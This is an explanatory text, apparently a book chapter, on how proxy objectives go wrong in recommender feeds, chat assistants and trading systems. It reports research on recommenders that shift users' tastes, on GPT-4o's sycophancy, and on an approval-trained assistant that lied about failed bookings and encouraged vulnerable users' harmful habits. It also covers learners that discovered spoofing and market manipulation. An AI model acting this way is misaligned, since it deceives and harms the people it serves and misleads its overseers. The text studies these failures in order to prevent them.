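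Bridging measures favour posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Suppose 40 percent of Democrats and 2 percent of Republicans approve of one post, while 15 percent of each party approve of another. If the two groups are the same size, ranking by average approval puts the first post ahead, at 21 percent to 15. Ranking by each post's approval in the party that likes it less puts the second ahead, at 15 percent to 2.

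This rule depends on knowing who belongs to which side. Suppose the 2 percent represents 10 approvals from 500 Republicans. If the post's supporters create 100 accounts that pose as Republicans and approve of it, the figure rises to 110 of 600, or 18 percent, and the post ranks first. Bridging could also bury a justified complaint that one side would prefer not to hear. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it, but a score for broad approval doesn't measure which of the two has happened.

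Two of their rankings did not require identifying users' politics, because software scored the text of each post for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Moving high-scoring posts up had no significant effect on polarisation by itself, but also moving down posts containing insults and moral outrage reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations, with no significant decline in users' experience. If a platform adopted this approach, writers might learn to phrase attacks in compassionate language.

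The experiment could not reveal this kind of gaming, because it changed what a few thousand people saw while creators kept writing for the platforms' usual rankings. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform switched, since creators would have a reason to be constructive. That incentive would also lead some creators to imitate whatever the software rewards. A platform can partly protect itself by keeping one measure, such as a survey, out of the objective and using it only to judge changes, ideally by comparison with a group that keeps the old feed for many months.

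Companies may worry that people will spend less time on their platforms if they adopt any of these measures. Across the five rankings, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. These figures cover only desktop browsers, but the rise on X suggests that its existing ranking was not maximising use, in which case X could have reduced polarisation without losing any. If a company will not accept a drop as small as Facebook's, its aims conflict, and a new formula will not resolve that conflict.

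### Addictive design in court

Courts and regulators have begun to deal with that kind of conflict. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for damage to the mental health of a young woman who says her addiction to their platforms began in childhood. The jury awarded $6 million. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge let the verdict stand, and Jacqueline So's *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (2026) dates that decision to June. Both companies appealed in July.

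The jury decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, which is a conflict of aims, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The verdict concerns one person and doesn't establish how many others the platforms have harmed. The feed experiments don't contradict it, because their participants were adults and their questions were mostly about politics. The award is small for companies of this size, so it will matter mainly if it survives appeal and other plaintiffs win similar cases.

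The European Commission can influence design more directly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those from recommender systems. The Commission opened cases covering addictive design against TikTok in February 2024 and against Facebook and Instagram that May. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the law, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. A company can respond to a preliminary finding before the Commission makes a final decision, which can include a fine of up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

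A regulator can require a company to remove autoplay and check that it has. Requiring a less addictive ranking is harder, because someone must first decide how to measure addiction. A limit on session length would treat the two eight-item sessions in Kleinberg and colleagues' model alike, although one gives the user four times as much benefit as the other.

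## Systems that change the people who rate them

Kleinberg and colleagues' model holds people's tastes fixed, but what a feed shows people this month can affect what they click on next month. A recommender can therefore raise its score either by finding posts that suit its users or by changing its users so that they are easier to satisfy. A preference shift is a change in what users want that is caused by the system serving them.

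A system rewarded for total clicks over a longer horizon can gain a lot from shifting a user's tastes, but one rewarded only for the next click gains nothing, because the benefit comes later. Suppose a platform shows a user two posts in a row. At first, the user clicks on gardening posts 30 percent of the time and on angry political posts 20 percent of the time. Gardening posts don't affect the user's tastes, but seeing one angry political post raises the chance that the user clicks on the next one to 45 percent.

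| First post | Clicks in period 1 | Clicks in period 2 | Total clicks | Total by the user's original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening, then gardening | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Politics, then politics | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

A system that maximises clicks on the next post alone shows gardening. A system that maximises total clicks starts with politics, the less welcome post, because it loses 0.10 clicks now and gains 0.15 later. The loss stays at 0.10 however many posts follow, but the gain grows, reaching 1.5 over ten later posts. The last column values both posts by the tastes the user started with, and by that measure starting with politics is a third worse.

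### Learning to change the user

Rewarding only the next click may not remove the problem. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden if a system behaves as though the incentive were absent, and they showed that changing the training method can reveal it. They tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A learner rewarded only for the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did.

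The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. Many learners began to cooperate. Cooperating in one round gave a learner an advantage in the next, so selection favoured cooperation even though nobody had rewarded planning ahead. A company could accidentally do the same if it trained its recommenders on the next click but kept whichever version had the best monthly figures.

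Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, in which seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly, which suggests that weak systems can look safe. To prevent it, they rotated learners among different copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not in the recommender.

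*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) named the problem "user tampering" and proposed a test for it. A system exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The paper's simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. In the simulation, seeing a post from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's posts afterwards.

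The system learned to exploit this. With a left-wing user, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing responses to left-wing and centrist posts. It then showed mainly right-wing posts, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the user now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but did not use this strategy on centrists because it could not polarise them. A simple alternative, which recommended posts at random for a third of the session and then stuck to the most successful source, earned a similar reward, so the learned system gained few clicks by polarising its users.

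The system changed the user, who is part of the environment it acts in. It counted clicks correctly throughout, so protecting the scoring would not have helped. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider rewarding a system by a fixed model of each user's tastes instead of by clicks. But a user who became interested in politics without the system's influence would then keep getting an outdated feed.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict shifts before a recommender goes live. Their method learns from records of what earlier recommenders offered and what users chose. It infers users' tastes from those choices and simulates how the tastes would develop under a new recommender. The researchers then compare the result with two benchmarks: the tastes users started with, and the tastes they would develop if recommendations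 were random, which serve as a rough version of natural change. The penalised recommender maximises

r(current tastes) + ν₁ × r(starting tastes) + ν₂ × r(natural tastes),

where r is the value of the chosen items according to each set of tastes, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. The unpenalised recommenders maximise only the first term.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
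|---|---|---|---|
| Users' current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender scored highest on users' current tastes, the only measure in an ordinary engagement objective. Judged by users' initial tastes, its recommendations had negative value. Adding the penalty made that value positive but reduced engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though a company probably would not. The penalised recommender's engagement was about 8 percent lower than the short-horizon recommender's.

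The penalised system scored well partly because the researchers trained it on the same three measures they used to judge it. They also tested whether a model learned from past records could stand in for the true users. The learned model ranked the penalised and unpenalised systems correctly but overestimated the value of the unpenalised system's recommendations. Judged by users' starting tastes, it put that value at 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08. A company relying on such an estimate could underestimate the harm.

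All three studies used simulated users programmed to change in response to recommendations. The studies show what a learning system might do if people respond this way, but they don't measure how much people do. In a study of real users, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithm changed people's political opinions and the accounts they followed. They did not show that the system had learned to cause those changes because they raised engagement. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

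### Which shifts are illegitimate

One objection is that commercial recommenders often plan over short horizons, but this is only a partial defence. Carroll and colleagues accept that recommenders have traditionally served users' current desires, but they describe long-term optimisation as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. In their simulation, the short-horizon recommender also pushed users towards the same tastes as the long-horizon one, though less strongly. This shift was a side effect of serving what people clicked.

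A deeper objection is that all media change tastes, as do teachers and friends, and few people would want a music service that never introduced anyone to jazz. Krueger and colleagues agree that such shifts are not inherently bad, and that people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. They therefore distinguish a system with no incentive to change preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them, which might interfere in another way by stopping people from changing.

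Critics of recommenders need a way to tell illegitimate shifts in taste from welcome ones, and every simple rule has a flaw. If we judge by people's starting tastes, we condemn a music service for teaching someone to love jazz. Using their later tastes instead means approving of any system that leaves people pleased with whatever it gives them. We could also compare against the "natural" tastes people would develop under random recommendations, but those depend on what the platform stocks and may drift towards clickbait if most of it is clickbait.

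Kasirzadeh and Evans' test doesn't require ranking tastes, because it depends only on whether the system's influence on users altered its recommendations. However, it would flag a language-learning app that assigns dull grammar now so that learners can enjoy novels later, and it would miss harm that a system causes by accident. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a more formal comparison of eight definitions of alignment for cases where preferences can change, and finds that each either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

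Carroll and colleagues use their benchmarks more modestly, treating a large departure from them as a reason to investigate. This seems the most defensible use of the method because a person can then consider what changed and whether users would object.

### The assistant that agreed too much

Companies also use people's ratings to train chat assistants. An assistant can earn a good rating by answering well or by flattering users and agreeing with them too much, which researchers call sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the measurement of sycophancy to Perez and colleagues, who found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer.

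The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

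OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

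An added signal can outweigh the primary one. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.80 on the primary signal and gets a thumbs-up from 60 percent of users, while a flattering answer scores 0.70 and gets one from 75 percent. If approval is added with a weight of 0.5, the honest answer wins by 1.10 to 1.075. If the weight rises to 1, the flattering answer wins by 1.45 to 1.40, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the primary signal.

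Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests of coding, mathematics, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no test required for release measured it. OpenAI launched the new version because users had responded well.

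The A/B tests were not an independent check because they measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well in these tests. The offline tests did not use those ratings, but they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. The expert testers' unease was therefore the only reason to hold the update back. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call".

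The company completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results are good.

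OpenAI's quick withdrawal suggests a proxy fault, since the company did not want what its reward had produced. OpenAI blamed short-term feedback and proposed, as one remedy, giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help if people come to regret flattery. But a long-term measure also rewards an assistant for making its users easier to satisfy, just as total clicks do in the two-post example.

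### Singling out susceptible users

Flattery that reaches everyone is fairly easy to notice, and ChatGPT's users noticed it within days. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on user approval can also produce harm that affects very few people. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

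In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed where the user could not see it. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about problems such as drug use, and the researchers set up just 2 percent of them to reward encouragement. The assistant learned to encourage these users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised them from background descriptions of their character, even when those descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

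A model earns more approval by treating susceptible users differently from other users than by treating everyone alike, so training favours this behaviour whenever the model can tell the two groups apart. The behaviour is also hard to detect. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will see two with susceptible users on average, and has a 13 percent chance of seeing none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 percent susceptible users.

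Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and deliberately made their feedback exploitable. Their study therefore shows what training on approval can produce, but it doesn't show that any company's assistant behaves this way. It gives deployers a reason to examine conversations with vulnerable users separately, since an average over all users can hide harm to them.

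### Current models on health and money

In medicine, an assistant that defers to a user can reinforce a dangerous mistake. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 an AI system convinced Riley that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment until it was too late, and died of the cancer.

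One study tested nine models on 1,391 cases from exam-style questions and medical case reports. A simulated patient described the symptoms, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any medical information. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis as the most likely in 23.2 percent of conversations. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, the figure was 32.1 percent.

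Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions of the two most widely used consumer assistants at the time, did best. Claude adopted close but wrong diagnoses in 10.7 percent of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 15.7 percent. Claude never accepted an invented disease, while GPT-5.6 Luna accepted one in 2.8 percent of conversations. Gemma-3-27B, an older open model, accepted one in half of conversations, and a version of Gemma with extra medical training did so about half as often.

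Models can also change a diagnosis without adopting the patient's belief. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5 percent of conversations about close alternatives, usually to something the patient had not suggested. Across the models, a patient who only expressed doubt changed the diagnosis more often than most patients who named a disease. The models may therefore be reacting more to disagreement than to the particular belief. Some of their first diagnoses were wrong, so a few of these changes may have been improvements.

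Results on financial questions are more mixed. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on analysts' questions about company filings. When a user rejected an answer and proposed a wrong one, GPT-5.2's accuracy stayed at 87 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 89 to 69 percent. When the prompt instead described a user whose beliefs and preferences conflicted with the right answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 49 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 83 to 24 percent.

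In 76 percent of its wrong answers, GPT-5.2 did not acknowledge that those preferences had influenced it, so a reader would often have had no warning. Its accuracy rose to 67 percent when another model removed the preferences beforehand. The researchers, who work for the AI company Writer, designed the preferences to mislead, and the tasks were not ordinary questions about savings or loans. The results therefore don't indicate how often consumers get bad financial advice.

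An assistant may also favour the person it works for without any pressure in the conversation. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut its investment spending. In some trials, a cut would lift profits enough to earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. Putting the bonus at stake raised the recommended cut by 8.1 percentage points when the model reported to the chief executive and by 4.3 points when it reported to an outside auditor. The difference between the two increases is small and borderline statistically significant. Three of the eight models, mostly older or smaller ones, showed no significant increase when reporting to the chief executive.

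Human advisers also give way to pressure, so they are a fairer standard than perfection. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that language models resist pressure from motivated investors better than people do. These tests also do not establish that approval training caused the errors. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how much sycophancy came from this training and how much from the text models first learn from.

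### What flattery does to people

The strongest evidence on users comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51 percent of Reddit disputes in which the community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

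Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic assistant. After one eight-turn conversation, those with the sycophantic assistant rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a separate experiment, neither giving the assistant a neutral, machine-like style nor telling people that the advice came from an AI weakened the effect.

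Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic assistant, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In the preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated its responses about 9 percent higher in quality. A company that trains on such ratings will therefore tend to reinforce the behaviour, and if it wants customers to return, it has a commercial reason not to correct it. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) compares this with social media's earlier pursuit of narrow measures of growth and warns that repeating the mistake with more capable systems could do far more harm. If a company knows that flattery harms its users but keeps it because they return, the problem has changed from a faulty proxy to a conflict between the company's aims and its users' interests.

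The experiments measured what people intended to do but did not check whether they later apologised. They compared two assistants and had no group that used neither, so part of the gap may come from the non-sycophantic assistant making people doubt themselves. The gap would still matter to a designer choosing between the two.

Cheng and colleagues' results support two parts of the concern about preference shifts, namely that flattery raises an assistant's ratings and that it changes how people judge their own conduct. The researchers did not test whether people used to flattery become easier to please, or rate honest answers lower than they once would have. Testing this would require assigning people to different assistants for months and then asking everyone to rate the same answers.

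## Setting the objective of a trading system

A trading system can move the prices used to score it, much as a chat assistant can influence the people who rate it. On May 6, 2010, a simple program did this on a very large scale. To protect its shares against a falling market, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company set its program to target sales equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

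Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and stock markets, published their findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the findings at length. The program began selling at 2:32 p.m. New York time and sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, while the price fell rapidly. By then, waiting orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number that morning. The exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover.

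The fall had already spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal.

### A target that could feed on itself

The 9 percent rule uses trading volume as a proxy for how much selling the market can absorb. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. This usually makes sense, because a busy market tends to have more buyers. But volume also rises when middlemen pass the same contracts back and forth, and the program then sells faster even though there are no new buyers.

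Suppose that other trading stays at 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading within the minute, counting the sale itself and any resales. The program's sales then settle at

sales per minute = 900 / (1 − 0.09k).

| Trading caused by each contract sold (k) | Program's sales per minute | Total volume per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989 | 10,989 |
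| 5 | 1,636 | 18,182 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 100,000 |
| 12 | Rise without limit | Rises without limit |

When k is 10, the program sells 900 contracts in the first minute, 1,710 in the second and 2,439 in the third, and its sales per minute keep rising towards 9,000. The values of k are invented, but they show how a program following a rule that looks cautious can cause its own selling to speed up.

In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), writing from inside the SEC's investigation, reports that with no limit on price or time, the program finished much faster than might have been expected, and ordinary buyers could not keep up. Berman also warns that volume is not always a good sign of liquidity, which is how easily people can trade without moving the price.

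The program followed a 9 percent target that somebody had chosen, and it did no learning. The fault was in that objective, so a learning system trained to hit the same target would have sold just as fast.

### How much of the crash the program caused

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, defended the order as legitimate hedging. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's volume, and that the program sold more than half of them while prices were rising. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the program made up less than 5 percent of sales.

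Berman agrees that the program's sales did not match every move in the price, but argues that they changed how other traders behaved several minutes later. Findings by Kirilenko and colleagues also suggest that the order was too large for the market. Over the four days they studied, the middlemen's combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so the middlemen could take on only a small part of the 75,000-contract order.

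CME Group's 5 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The program sold 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, so if volume nearly doubles from one minute to the next, the program's share of current volume falls below 5 percent even as it sells more. So a small share at the worst moment is consistent with the feedback described above.

Other causes probably contributed. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, find suggestive evidence that traders stopped linking prices across markets, which left the seller dependent on buyers in one market. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later admitted to manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including May 6, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16*. Hedgeweek reports that his deceptive orders that day made up 20 to 29 percent of all waiting sell orders. He cancelled them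 at 2:40, about five minutes before the price hit its low, so they may have weakened the market beforehand but can't directly explain the last part of the fall.

The program was therefore probably an important cause of the crash, but not the only one. Its objective also served its owner badly. Menkveld and Yueshen show that a crash of this kind can be extremely costly for a large seller, so the problem was a poor proxy for the owner's aims rather than a conflict between those aims and other people's.

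### Benchmark prices, profit and risk

Systems that execute someone else's order, like the 2010 program, are usually judged by their cost against a benchmark price, such as the price when the decision to trade was made. If a pension fund decides to buy 100,000 shares when the price is $50 and pays an average of $50.20, the cost is $20,000.

Another benchmark is the average price of all trades during the order, weighted by size. Its serious flaw is that the fund's own purchases count towards the average. Suppose the fund does nearly all the buying and pushes the price steadily from $50 to $52. It pays about $51 a share, which is also the market average, so its measured cost is close to zero. Measured against the starting price, the cost is about $1 a share, or about $100,000 in total.

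A score based on the starting price is also flawed if it counts only completed trades. A program could buy 60,000 of 100,000 shares at the starting price of $50, then stop buying when the price rises. Its score would be perfect, but if the price reaches $53, the fund must pay an extra $120,000 to finish the order. Designers should therefore score unfinished orders as if they had been completed at the latest price.

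Systems that choose their own trades usually have profit as their objective. Profit alone doesn't account for risk, so many designers divide the average return by how much returns vary, or subtract a penalty for variation. Both methods discourage large swings in returns but can favour strategies with rare, very large losses. Suppose a strategy earns about $10,000 on most days and has a 1 in 250 chance each day of losing $3 million. It loses about $2,000 a day on average, but a 100-day test has a 67 percent chance of missing the large loss, in which case the strategy appears to earn a steady profit with almost no risk. A cap on the size of the position is safer because it limits losses even if the records contain no crash.

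None of these objectives accounts for the effects on other traders. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which tested 15 language models in simulated asset markets, found that agents that raise their own profit can make prices more volatile for everyone. These objectives also treat profit made by deceiving other people the same as profit made by forecasting well.

### Learning to manipulate a market

Market manipulation means moving prices artificially for gain. One form is spoofing, in which a trader places orders it intends to cancel, so that others misjudge supply or demand. Several researchers have asked whether a system whose only objective is profit would discover such tactics.

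*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled a trader as moving through a small grid towards a target level of growth. A blocked square represented a shortage of people willing to trade, and manipulation could move the block. When honest and manipulative actions cost the same, manipulation was among the best choices in most positions. However, the researchers supplied the manipulative actions and chose a grid where those actions could help the trader. They acknowledge that manipulation might not be the best choice in other grids.

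In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) came closer to showing a trading system discover manipulation unprompted. The trader had no built-in strategy and was given 800 chances to buy, sell or wait. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies and alters the most successful candidates, searched for the most profitable sequence of actions over 15 million simulated runs. The winning sequence drove the price up and profited from other traders who followed the trend.

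Mizuta then repeated the search with prices fixed in advance, as in a backtest, where a system trades at historical prices. The trader could no longer move the price by buying, and it simply bought shares priced below their underlying value. Good behaviour in a backtest therefore doesn't show that a system will behave well in a market that reacts to it. The danger is greater if the system keeps learning from live trades, because its data then include the effects of its own orders.

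Mizuta ran the full search only once, with the same simulated traders throughout. The result shows that a search for profit can find manipulation, but not how often it would.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, examined when a reinforcement learning system is likely to discover price manipulation. Their trader had to start and finish with no holdings, in a market where its trades moved the price. They compared a reinforcement learning system with a conventional method that knew the correct model of the market but had to estimate the model's parameters from data.

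| Random movement in prices | Result |
|---|---|
| Low | Both methods found profitable manipulation, and the conventional one did better |
| Intermediate | Reinforcement learning did better, even with little data |
| High | Neither method found it |

Random price movements make it harder for a trader to see the effect of its own orders, which may protect volatile markets. But the learner at intermediate volatility learned to manipulate the market without being told how it worked, so a designer's ignorance of manipulation doesn't prevent it. Tsaknaki and colleagues connect this risk to reward misspecification. Their experiment doesn't show that an ordinary profit-seeking system would manipulate the market, because the task's rules left no other way to make an expected profit.

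Systems may also manipulate markets through what they publish. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, describes a simulated trader that controlled a language model posting on a social feed. The trader learned to mislead another trader that followed public sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50 percent.

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) reviews several simulations of spoofing, including one in which a model learned to disguise it as legitimate trading, and concludes that spoofing by such models is common. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because researchers built these simulated markets to study manipulation, and the results can't show how common spoofing would be elsewhere.

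### Training the behaviour away

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tried to prevent spoofing during training. Byrd first trained a detector to recognise a hand-written spoofing program in a simulated stock market. A learner rewarded for profit, minus a small charge for each request to the exchange, then discovered spoofing on its own.

Byrd tested two remedies. One reduced the reward for a profitable trade according to the detector's score, so that a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 counted as $100. The other made the learner less likely to choose suspicious actions. For comparison, Byrd also built a learner that could only buy immediately, sell immediately or do nothing.

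| Trader | Average daily profit | Detector's score (0 to 1) | Average result for traders who relied on the order book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rules | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Learner with only three actions | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Learner steered away from suspicious actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

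Both remedies cut the detector's score by about 90 percent or more and kept about a third of the profit. Byrd concludes that these learners made good profits without learning to spoof.

The other columns show that the retrained learners earned about 40 times as much as the hand-written honest trader, and that other traders still lost about 50 times as much to them. The learners may have found a much better honest strategy, or they may have found a harmful one that the detector missed. The detector can't show which, because Byrd used it both to train the learners and to judge them, much as OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings in both the reward and the A/B tests. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour that the detector can detect. A better test would use an independent detector or have people review the trades.

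### Language models as traders

Unlike a learner trained from scratch, a language model starts trading with some information about market rules. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave two current models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, legitimate jobs in a simulated market. One job was to buy a fixed quantity at a low price, and the other was to act as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time.

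Neither model triggered an alert while buying. As market makers, they triggered alerts only for self-trading, in which a new order matches one of the model's own waiting orders. Self-trades can give a false impression of activity, but they can also be careless mistakes. Without limits on its orders, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions, and in 2 of 30 when the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku did so in 3 of 240 sessions.

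Limits that rejected such orders necessarily removed every alert. They also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15 percent. Most of that reduction probably came from another rule, which limited how many prices a trader could quote at once and caused 63 of the 89 rejections. The reminder did not detectably reduce Sonnet's trading, but it made Haiku trade less without reducing its alerts. A deployer should therefore test instructions and limits on the model it plans to use.

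When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet outright to design manipulative trading, it refused all 240 times. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one prompt. The sessions lasted only 12 minutes, and nobody trained the models on their trading profits. Such training could weaken a model's caution.

Nandi and colleagues note that brokers already let AI agents place and cancel orders for customers. There is little evidence from live markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to agents trading live, so the simulations can't yet be compared with what these agents do for customers.

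### Why a fine may not be enough

A designer could treat a fine as one more cost and subtract its expected value from profit. Suppose a manipulative trade earns $100,000 and has a 5 percent chance of leading to a $1,000,000 fine. The expected fine is 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000, so the trade still earns $50,000 on average, and a system that maximises average profit will make it.

If G is the gain and q is the chance of being fined, the fine must exceed G / q to make the trade unprofitable. In this example, that threshold is $2 million. If investigators catch only 1 percent of such trades, the threshold rises to $10 million.

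A fine large enough to make manipulation unprofitable on average may still fail to deter a learning system. A $3 million fine would turn the average gain from the trade into an average loss of $50,000. But a system that tries the trade 20 times during training has a 36 percent chance of never being fined, and would then learn that manipulation is profitable.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues found that a penalty of about 4.5 times the ordinary cost of a trade eliminated manipulation in their model, but the model penalized every manipulative act. If regulators caught one act in 20, the fine would need to be about 90 times the cost of a trade to have the same average effect. Reducing the chance that manipulation changed the market worked less well than penalties.

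A designer can make an internal penalty more certain than a legal fine by applying it whenever a detector raises an alert. The detector is then the weak point, as it was in Byrd's experiment.

A hard limit, by contrast, blocks an order regardless of its expected profit. Byrd's three-action learner could not spoof because it had no way to leave an order waiting and then cancel it. But the same restriction would stop legitimate market makers, who must cancel old offers when prices change. Limits on single orders also do not prevent harm from a series of orders that each look acceptable.

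Hard limits are best for dangers that a designer can state in numbers, such as an oversized position or selling too fast. In 2010, the program took about 20 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. A cap of 1,500 contracts a minute would have stretched the sale to at least 50 minutes. A price limit could have paused the sale as prices fell. Either control would have left the fund partly unprotected for longer, so someone would have had to decide how much delay was acceptable. Penalties and surveillance are more useful for conduct that depends on context.

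### Controls that firms must have

Regulators already require many of these controls. In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule applies to brokers that connect themselves or their customers to a stock exchange. In the European Union, the main rules are MiFID II, a directive on financial markets, and its detailed standards for algorithmic trading. The UK kept similar requirements when it left the EU.

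| Control | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before trading | Brokers must block orders that exceed credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes | Trading firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages |
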